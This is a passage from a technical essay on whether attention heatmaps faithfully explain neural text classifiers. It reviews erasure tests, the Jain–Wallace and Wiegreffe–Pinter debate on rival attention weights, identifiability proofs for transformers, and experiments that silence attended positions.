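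They use these two assumptions to clarify the dispute over attention at the time. Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that led to the same decision on individual inputs, an approach that relies on the prediction assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply relies more on the model assumption.

Heatmaps depend most directly on **the linearity assumption**, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that their contributions are independent of each other. The corollary is that heatmaps can be faithful "under certain circumstances". Jacovi and Goldberg state in a footnote that they do not necessarily endorse the assumption.

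It holds exactly for some models. Logistic regression, one of the methods in the hospital study, adds up fixed word scores, so shading each word by its score shows how the model arrived at its total. It fails when one word's effect depends on another. For example, a toy model might score "good" as +1, "not good" as −1 and "not" by itself as 0. Adding "not" lowers the score by 2 if "good" is present and does nothing otherwise, so no single number describes the contribution of "not". A heatmap could shade both words, but it would look the same for a model that scored "good" as positive despite the negation.

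Shanklin and colleagues show that joint effects can change which reasons a person hears. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the joint effect into 2 points for each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

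Words can also be redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and either would be enough for a positive prediction, deleting only one doesn't change the prediction. Leave-one-out then gives both words an importance of zero, although the prediction depends on at least one of them being present.

Attention violates independence because each word's weight depends on the other words' scores, and because hidden states mix information from several words. A heatmap of a transformer can still be roughly right where interactions between words are weak, but someone has to check that for the particular model and text.

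### Testing a heatmap by deleting words

The usual check is erasure. If a heatmap correctly picks out the words a prediction depends on, deleting the darkest words should change the prediction, and deleting the palest should not. In 2019 two groups turned this idea into a pair of scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the full text x, and R for the set of highlighted words. Then:

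comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.55, and to 90% with only those words, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good. High comprehensiveness means the prediction needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency means those words were nearly enough by themselves. To apply the scores to a heatmap, a researcher has to choose how many of the top words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

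These scores improve on leave-one-out by treating the highlighted words as a set. Deleting "not good" as a unit measures the joint effect of the two words. The scores also need no human opinion and work equally well on wrong predictions, both of which Jacovi and Goldberg require.

But the two scores can disagree about which explanation is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an invented model that has four input features, which we can think of as four words. It gives its prediction a probability of 1 when all four are present. Deleting the words one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Three explanations each highlight two words:

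| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Second and third | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Third and fourth | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The third and fourth words score best on comprehensiveness, and the second and third score best on sufficiency. Leave-one-out would rank the first and second highest, but that pair scores worst on both of the other tests. This matters because researchers often check attention weights against leave-one-out. In a model like this one, a heatmap could match leave-one-out perfectly and score worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, or score well on those two and correlate badly with leave-one-out.

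All three measurements are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they test different claims, and that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which one is meant. Highlighting some words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it without the rest. Numerical scores could also predict how far the output would move if each word changed. A heatmap looks the same in every case, so whoever presents it has to state which claim they intend before anyone can test it. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the choice of claim should depend on what the explanation is for. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to correct needs to know which changes would affect the decision.

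Deletion also produces text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the probability may fall because the sentence is broken and not because those particular words are missing. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler version that blanks out words at random. For sufficiency, the chance of keeping each word equals its score in the explanation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this creates a bias, since a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and may do better for that reason alone.

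This would be a serious problem for attention weights, because the expected number of surviving words is the sum of the scores, and attention weights sum to 1. Used directly, they would leave one token on average, however long the text was. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same fraction of words on average. They used the corrected test to compare several explanation methods, including raw attention from the last layer, on versions of the language models Llama and Mistral, and found that no method dominated on sufficiency.

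Huang and Chan also separate two effects that ordinary deletion combines. When words are deleted, a transformer computes new attention weights from what remains, so the output may change because the words' information is gone or because the weights have changed. They therefore run the test twice, once letting the weights change and once holding them at their values for the original text. The second version better matches an attention heatmap, which describes only how the model combined information from the original text.

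### Faithful enough to use

Because the assumptions are imperfect and the tests disagree, it is easy to find cases where an explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that most papers on faithfulness did this. Someone would propose a method, and someone else would find a counterexample and declare the method unfaithful. They considered this unproductive because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and is bound to deviate from what the model did on some inputs. They concluded that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

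This is nearly the same argument as Rudin's, that an explanation that matched its model completely would be the model. In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the attention debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues likewise observe that the black box itself would be the most faithful explanation if readability didn't matter. Rudin concludes that people should stop relying on explanations of black-box models when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and that the field needs a way to determine when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice.

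Both sides slightly overstate the premise, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. For example, "Deleting these three words would reverse the prediction" omits almost everything about the model but can still be true. An account of the entire computation can't be both complete and simple, but few people who look at a heatmap need one.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness in two ways, the first being by model and task. They imagine a method that is unfaithful for some question-answering task but faithful for judging the sentiment of film reviews. The evidence on attention that Bibal and colleagues collected also varies by task, but in the opposite direction from this example. In a 2019 comparison by Vashishth and colleagues, attention appeared to explain little when a recurrent network classified a single text, as in sentiment analysis. It appeared to explain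 more when the task involved a second text, as in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. A result for one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another, and Chaszczewicz concludes that attention explanations come with no guarantee that holds across tasks.

The second way to grade faithfulness is by input. A method might be reliable for a region of similar inputs, or even for a single input, but fail elsewhere. Grading by input would answer Rudin's complaint about explanations that are right 90% of the time. A judge with one defendant needs to know whether the explanation for that defendant is wrong, and an average over a task is little help with that.

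A hospital could test whether attention heatmaps show what a network like the one Mullenbach and colleagues built depends on. It would first state a specific claim, such as that the network would no longer assign a code if the most attended snippet were missing. It would then delete that snippet from many past summaries, including ones where the code was wrong, and count how often the code disappeared. For comparison, it would delete random snippets of the same length, and also the snippets that the earlier study's description search would pick without using the network. If deleting the attended snippets made the code disappear much more often than either comparison did, the staff would have good grounds for reading the heatmaps as showing what the network depended on. If this held only for common diagnoses, they should read the heatmaps that way only for those diagnoses.

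The hospital can also easily check a claim this specific in an individual case by deleting the snippet from the patient's summary and running the network once more. The heatmap gives a quick guess at what mattered, and the extra run tests that guess, though the broken text left by the deletion could itself change the output. A good result would justify only the claim that the output depends on the snippet. It wouldn't show why the network gave weight to the snippet, or whether it used the snippet in the way a doctor would.

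Jacovi and Goldberg left the task of developing a formal measure of faithfulness to other researchers, and progress has been patchy. Two years later, Bibal and colleagues wrote that how to evaluate faithfulness "is still open", and noted that researchers generally judged attention by its agreement with gradients and similar methods, which can themselves mislead. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By these classifications, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of just 25, so the percentages are approximate, but errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

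Rudin co-authored that paper, which still favors interpretable models where they are feasible. It also acknowledges that large language models have no known form that is interpretable by design, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them. Rudin's advice is practical for the judge, because a list of three rules predicts re-arrest about as well as the commercial tool and needs no heatmap. No such substitute exists for a language model, so the choice is between explanations that have been tested for the purpose and those that have not.

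## Whether an explanation must be the only one

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if heatmaps faithfully explain a model's predictions, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The weights they examined often met neither requirement. Most of the dispute that followed was about the second requirement, because under it an explanation fails whenever another one would fit the prediction equally well.

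Most of Jain and Wallace's models were recurrent networks with one attention layer, followed by a final layer that turns the weighted sum of the hidden states into a prediction. Each word gets a single weight, so a heatmap should be more likely to explain the prediction here than in a transformer. For comparison, they also built averaging models, which replace the recurrent network with a small layer that processes each word by itself, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours.

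### Agreement with other measures

For each test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with the rankings by gradient importance and by leave-one-out. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of the pairs. The gradients were computed with the attention weights held fixed, so they measure how the output responds to a small change in a word while its weight stays at the value shown in the heatmap.

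The table gives the average τ for each task. Where Jain and Wallace reported several classes or subtasks, it gives the range.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets that report drug side effects | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
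| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes, from hospital summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia, from hospital summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions about toy stories (bAbI, three tasks) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
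| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The correlation between attention and gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47 with a recurrent network and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference arises because recurrent hidden states mix information from different words.

One objection is that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking is arbitrary and lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accepted that this could happen, and that agreement might be strong among the few most important words. But the same noise should also affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, and except on SNLI, those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

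In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested five newer saliency methods by the standard that Jain and Wallace had set for attention, which was agreement with other ways of scoring words. They used recurrent models and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and scored 500 texts from each of five data sets. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per word. Across both models, the saliency methods had an average correlation of 0.22 with each other and 0.17 with attention. On DistilBERT alone, they averaged only 0.09 with each other and 0.16 with attention. Anyone who rejects attention in DistilBERT because of these low correlations would have to reject the saliency methods too.

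*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer study from the same group, includes a film-review sentence for which the methods highlight roughly the same words, yet their rankings have an average τ of 0.01. The rankings differ mainly among the lower-ranked words, where a person looking at the heatmaps would hardly notice. Neely and colleagues also question whether there is one ideal ranking that others should match. Each ranking may capture a narrow part of what the model does, in which case two faithful rankings could disagree. They recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention, and suggest checking explanations against human intuition for the use at hand, though this would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

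The results for recurrent models are less favourable to attention. On the two film-review tasks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two of the saliency methods, correlated with each other at 0.73 and 0.87. LIME, which alters the input instead of using gradients, correlated with Integrated Gradients at 0.65 and 0.50. Attention correlated with the five methods at only 0.11 to 0.25. So for the kind of model and task that Jain and Wallace mostly studied, the other methods largely agree and attention is the outlier. Low correlation is weak evidence against attention in transformers, but it is still some evidence against it in their experiments.

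### Rival heatmaps

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights among a text's words 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. If the one dark word in a heatmap explains the answer, then moving its weight to a random word should usually change the answer. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight.

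Patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the attention weights for their summaries often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such a summary are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes, so the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight.

Because shuffling attention weights is a blunt method, "Attention is not Explanation" also uses an optimization program to find weights as different as possible from the originals that barely change the prediction. The output may move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. The paper calls the result an adversarial attention distribution and measures its difference from the original with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search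 got close to 0.69.

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a hostile film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and its heatmap highlighted "waste". Their search found other weights that highlighted "was" and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. They wrote that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so using the highlighted word to explain it is misleading.

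This argument depends on the unstated premise that a good explanation rules out any others. Without that premise, finding a second heatmap doesn't show that anything is wrong with the first. Jain and Wallace partly recognized this, noting that their search might be turning up other plausible explanations and that they would then want the model to highlight all of them.

Whether the premise is reasonable depends on what someone takes the heatmap to mean. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work and arrives at nine, and the train would also have got her there at nine. The bus still brought her to work, but that doesn't mean she would have been late without it. Similarly, the model did give most of its weight to "waste" when it scored the review, even if other weights would have produced the same score. The rival weights refute only the claim that the review scored 0.01 because the weight was on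 "waste" and not somewhere else.

The alternative attention weights don't refute the claim that the word "waste" mattered. The search changes only the weights, so "waste" stays in the text, and the recurrent network may already have passed information about it to the hidden state for "was". A model that gives all its weight to "was" could therefore still be relying on "waste". To find out, someone would have to delete the word and rerun the whole network.

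### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

The same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) rejected the unstated premise that an explanation must be the only one. Wiegreffe had worked on Mullenbach and colleagues' study of hospital codes. She and Pinter wrote that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so the existence of another doesn't make it false or meaningless.

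Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace had produced the rival weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the trained part of the model that computes them and chose new ones by hand, separately for each text. They never showed that a single model would produce all these rival weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the rivals should not be treated as equally good explanations. Jain and Wallace had conceded something close to this when they wrote that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

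Some of the rival attention weights are also less strange than they first appear. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that in the question-answering examples Jain and Wallace printed, the rival weights pick out another occurrence of the right word. In one bAbI example, John and Sandra both travelled to the garden and the question is where Sandra is, so either occurrence of "garden" would do as an answer.

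The objection about trained weights is a good argument against treating the two heatmaps for the film review as on a par, since the model produced one and an optimization program produced the other. But where the weights came from doesn't establish that the prediction depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests that bear more directly on this. Their conference slides match the tests to three requirements: attention should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful out of context.

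### Equal weights and random seeds

For the necessity test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the recurrent models with the same fixed weight on every word. They measured performance on six of the classification tasks with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
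|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, learning the attention weights improved the score by only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the two news tasks from the rest of their study because finding alternative weights proves nothing on a task where any weights work. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it also raises a problem for anyone who uses heatmaps. A heatmap for an AG News article looks much like one for a hospital summary, so readers can't tell from the picture that the AG News weights are close to irrelevant.

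The same test gives a different result for transformers. When Neely and colleagues used equal weights in DistilBERT, its accuracy on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.779 to 0.599. The recurrent model's accuracy fell only from 0.667 to 0.659. A recurrent network passes information between words before its attention layer, whereas a transformer does so only through attention. On IMDb, however, DistilBERT lost only about 0.01, so its attention weights matter much less for some tasks than for others.

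Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The eight models produced fairly similar weights on SST but very different weights for patients without diabetes. That variation makes the rival weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

This test can also count against attention. Someone who retrains the diabetes model could get a different heatmap for the same patient, in which case the first heatmap applied to only one trained copy of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this problem in their slides, where they list it as a bad sign for explanation if trained models can make similar predictions with different weights.

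### Training a whole rival model

Their third test answered their own complaint about hand-picked weights. They trained a second model, a, to imitate the predictions of the original model, b, while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD, the total variation distance, is the gap between the two models' predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their attention weights are, and the minus sign rewards the second model for having weights that differ from the first's. The number λ sets how much that reward counts. Training the second model this way is much harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, because a single set of parameters has to produce different weights for every text, including test texts not used in training.

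On all four remaining tasks, a rival model could perform about as well as the original with different attention weights. On IMDb, one rival had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, while its attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On SST, the weights could also change greatly with almost no loss in performance. On Diabetes, they could change less before performance fell. A rival with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original's F1 of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690.

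Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the prediction gap against the divergence in attention weights. If attention were hard to manipulate, the gap would rise quickly as the weights diverged. Most of their curves instead stayed flat until the divergence was large, and they admitted that this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. They still thought Jain and Wallace had greatly exaggerated the effect, because changing the weights separately for each text produces more divergence for a smaller change in prediction. In one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the weights chosen for that text alone fall entirely on one arbitrary word, while the trained rival still spreads its weight over several.

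The existence of these rival models refutes the objection that no model would ever produce such weights. It doesn't show that the original heatmap was wrong about the original model, since each heatmap may be accurate for its own model, just as the two sorting programs' logs are.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) offers some evidence for that reading. It estimates how much information the hidden states at each attention rank (the most attended word, the second most attended, and so on) carry about a model's output. In ordinary recurrent models with the 2014 form of attention, the ranking by attention mostly matched the ranking by information. In rival models trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. So the rivals seem to keep useful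 information in the hidden states they attend to. But this finding is about hidden states, and the hidden state at "was" may be informative because of some other word.

Wen and colleagues produced rival attention weights for all seven classification tasks in Jain and Wallace's study, but their method failed to produce different weights for question answering on bAbI and inference on SNLI. This might mean that attention is harder to manipulate when the model has to find the part of a text that bears on a question. Jain and Wallace had found rival weights for individual bAbI and SNLI examples, which is easier than finding them for a whole dataset.

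The training method may also have caused the failure. Wen and colleagues give no figures for these attempts, and the recurrent model that Neely and colleagues trained on SNLI did almost as well with equal weights (0.804) as with learned ones (0.807). If equal weights are good enough, a model with similar accuracy but quite different weights ought to exist, at least where the learned weights are far from equal. This isn't conclusive, because the two groups' models apply attention to the pair of sentences differently, but it is a reason not to treat the failed search as proof that no such model exists.

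### Weights as guides for a simpler model

For the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took attention weights from one model and gave them to another. The second model processes each word without access to the surrounding text, then combines the words using the weights it receives. If the weights pick out important words, they should help the second model. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
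|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the simple model learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from a trained rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat those the simple model learned itself on every task. The rival weights did badly on SST and IMDb, where they were worse than equal weights. Anaemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the data set's high share of positive cases and the few telling words in those cases, which made it difficult for the rival weights to move as far from the original ones.

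The IMDb result is the most informative. The rival model had an F1 of 0.905, but its weights lowered the simple model's F1 to 0.700. Since the simple model receives only the words themselves, the words that the rival highlights must be poor evidence of sentiment. The rival can do well only because its hidden states at those words carry information from elsewhere in the review. The original heatmap is therefore a much better guide than the rival one to which words matter for the task.

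That result does not yet show that the original heatmap is faithful. The test measures whether the weights help a different model find the right label, and it would give the same result if the original model depended partly on words it gave little weight to. The weights may also contain information about the label, because the recurrent network processes the whole review before computing them. It could learn to give more weight to negative words in reviews that are negative overall, and the simple model would then benefit from the recurrent network's judgement of the review.

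Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing. They also confirmed that rival weights exist for recurrent models on some classification tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to researchers who look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". But they defended using attention to offer plausible reasons, as well as the narrower claim that trained weights contain something meaningful about the relation between words and labels. Despite their titles, the two papers agree on most of the facts about recurrent classifiers and differ mainly over how much an explanation has to rule out.

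### Why rivals exist

The three-word example from the first section shows where rival weights come from. The values were 0.1, 2 and −1, the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the output was 0.466. Weights of 0, 0.489 and 0.511 give the same output, apart from rounding:

0 × 0.1 + 0.489 × 2 + 0.511 × (−1) ≈ 0.466

The word that had the largest weight now has a weight of zero. Weights of 0.807, 0.193 and 0 also work, as does any mixture of the two alternative sets. The three weights have to meet only two conditions, summing to 1 and producing an output of 0.466, so they can vary along a line until one of them reaches zero.

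Jain and Wallace's binary classifiers work in much the same way. The final layer multiplies the weighted sum of hidden states by a learned vector θ and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1 with a function σ:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ))

On the right-hand side, each word contributes one number, θ · hₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those numbers. The average IMDb review has 179 words, so its 179 weights can vary in 177 independent directions while still summing to 1 and giving the same prediction. Jain and Wallace also allowed the prediction to shift by up to 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point informally and said it was unsurprising that Jain and Wallace had found what they were looking for.

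Alternative weights for a transformer head must reproduce a whole vector rather than a single number, so they have less freedom. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much freedom remains. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so alternative weights must meet 65 conditions: they must reproduce all 64 entries of the head's output and sum to 1. A text of n tokens has n weights for each position, which leaves at least n − 65 directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. The weights are therefore in general not identifiable for texts of 66 tokens or more. With value vectors of 128 entries, a text of 1,000 tokens would leave at least 871 free directions.

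The weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can all move at least a little in any direction that preserves their sum and the head's output before one of them reaches zero. Infinitely many other sets of weights therefore give the same output, and everything the model computes afterwards, including the prediction, is also unchanged.

The proof doesn't show how much the alternative sets of weights differ, so infinitely many of them could produce heatmaps that a person can't tell apart. Brunner and colleagues note that the weights can move only very slightly in any direction that would lower a weight already close to zero, and long texts have many such weights. In an extreme case where one token has all the weight, there may be no alternative set.

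The proof also doesn't account for everything Jain and Wallace found. The average SST sentence has 19 words, and the hidden states in their recurrent models have at least 128 entries, so the weighted sum of 19 such vectors normally determines the weights uniquely. Rival weights for those sentences must therefore change the vector that leaves the attention layer, and the change disappears when the final layer reduces that vector to one number.

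Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raised Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection again for transformers. A head can't use just any weights, because it computes them from queries and keys. If queries and keys have 64 entries, at most 64 rows of the full grid of scores, which has one row for each position, can be independent, and the rest must be weighted sums of those.

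Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDb and analyzed reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights, then calculated the scores the head would have needed to produce them. Every alternative required a score matrix with more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have computed any of them for that text, whatever its queries and keys.

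They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, though still not guaranteed to be unique. The experiment is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds because they built the alternative weights from random combinations, and a random matrix nearly always has as many linearly independent rows as possible. A more careful search might find alternatives that an attention head could produce. They also proposed using shorter key vectors and longer value vectors, which allow fewer alternatives. These changes did not reduce accuracy in their tests on ten classification tasks.

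### Effective attention

Another response to rival sets of attention weights is to keep only what they have in common. Brunner and colleagues split a head's weights into two parts. One part adds nothing to the output because it cancels out when multiplied by the values. They call the other part effective attention. It is unique because all sets of weights that give the same output for the same values share it.

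In the three-word example, effective attention is 0.009, 0.186 and −0.093. These numbers still produce 0.466, and they have the smallest sum of squares of any that do. The first word's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.009 because the word's value is close to zero. But one of the numbers is negative and they add up to only 0.102, so they can't be read as shares.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested whether using effective attention changes what people would conclude from heatmaps. They trained BERT on five language tasks and compared ordinary with effective attention in all 144 heads. Ordinary heatmaps often have vertical stripes, where every position puts its weight on the same few tokens, usually the markers that BERT adds to its input. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, these stripes dominated 27.9% of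 the ordinary heatmaps and 11.5% of the effective ones. The share of heatmaps made of blocks, where words attend to others in the same sentence, rose from 4.5% with ordinary attention to 32.6% with effective attention.

Punctuation and the marker that separates passages lost most of their prominence in effective attention, while the marker at the start of the input kept its weight. In one example about new antibiotics, the ordinary heatmap was darkest at the separator and the effective one at the mentions of "antibiotics". Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers because it leaves out weight that has no effect on the output. But their percentages are estimates from an image classifier that other researchers had trained on 400 ordinary heatmaps. Effective attention can contain negative numbers, which were absent from that training data.

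In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to make the shared part readable as weights again by requiring it to sum to 1, and called the result efficient attention. In the three-word example, it is 0.328, 0.369 and 0.304 for both the original weights and the rival set of 0, 0.489 and 0.511. Efficient attention can be negative, although they argue that it never is. For a head with values of 0, 1 and 10 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the third number is about −0.04.

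Naim and Asher tested the idea on Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent models and report that the original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention. This is mathematically guaranteed only when both sets of weights produce the same vector from the same hidden states. Weights that lead to the same prediction but produce different vectors can differ in efficient attention, and on short texts they normally will, because efficient attention is then identical to the weights themselves.

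They also observe that efficient attention tends to be close to uniform, which they think may be why equal weights did so well on some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tasks. It is also nearly uniform in the three-word example, where it gives the first word 0.328. That value is neither the word's attention weight nor its share of the output, so the method loses both.

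## Whether changing the weights changes the answer

Jain and Wallace showed that a model can make the same prediction with very different attention weights. This doesn't show whether the original prediction depended on the most attended word, because changing all the weights at once can compensate for reducing any one of them. A more direct test is to set only that word's weight to zero and check whether the output changes.

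### Silencing the most attended position

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this for classifiers trained on four data sets. The classifiers sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, and IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating. Their main model has two attention layers. The first combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second combines those vectors into one vector for the text. They tested only the last attention layer, so the positions they silenced in this model were whole sentences.

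Serrano and Smith set one weight to zero, divided the others by their new total so they again summed to 1, and ran the classification layer on the result. Without the division, the text's vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. The hidden states don't change, so they keep any information the network had already copied from the zero-weighted position to other positions. Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. It requires the weights to reflect only the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not the importance of the words in the text.

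A little algebra shows what the test measures. Let α be the weight on the silenced position, h its vector, and r the weighted average of the remaining vectors. Silencing the position moves the attention layer's output by

α × (r − h)

Silencing a hidden state shifts the attention output in proportion to that state's weight, which is why attention should have some connection with importance. But the shift is also proportional to the difference between the silenced state and the rest. If all the hidden states are alike, silencing any one of them has almost no effect, however much attention it received.

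Serrano and Smith compared the most attended position in each text with another chosen at random. In the vast majority of texts, setting the most attended position's weight to zero changed the output probabilities more than doing the same to the other. The exceptions were mostly texts where the two weights were nearly equal. This counts in favour of attention as an explanation, but the difference in effect was often tiny, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4.

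The classifier's decision changed even less often. In the two-layer recurrent models, silencing the most attended sentence flipped about 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the data set. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, silencing neither that sentence nor the random one changed the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually attend over ten or fewer sentences, with an average of 4.3 for Amazon reviews.

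Redundancy probably explains part of why the decision usually didn't flip, since a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences. An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the sentence. But these classifiers would usually have given the same answer without the darkest sentence in the heatmap, which contradicts a common way of reading it.

### Silencing positions in order

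To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed positions from the attention one after another, starting with the most attended, until the decision changed. If attention ranks positions by importance, a few removals should be enough to change it. Trying every set of positions would have taken far too long, so they compared the attention order with three alternatives. One was random. Another ranked positions by gradient, meaning how fast the winning class's probability rises as a position's attention weight rises. The last ranked them by this gradient multiplied by the weight.

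The three-word example from the first section shows what the gradient adds. If the head's output is the prediction, the gradient for each weight is the word's value (0.1, 2 and −1). Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives the word's contribution to the output, which ranks the second word highest instead of the first.

Removing positions in order of attention often changed the model's decision sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in order of gradient usually changed it sooner still. Sixteen of the models had an encoder, a recurrent or convolutional network that mixes information between positions before attention. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

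In 14 of the 24 models, however, silencing the position with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than silencing the most attended one. Silencing the position with the highest product of weight and gradient flipped more decisions than silencing the most attended one in all 24. Attention is therefore a reasonable guide to one important position but a poor guide to the set of positions that a decision depends on. For recurrent models that attended directly to words, no removal order was very informative, since the decision often changed only after a large share of the words were removed.

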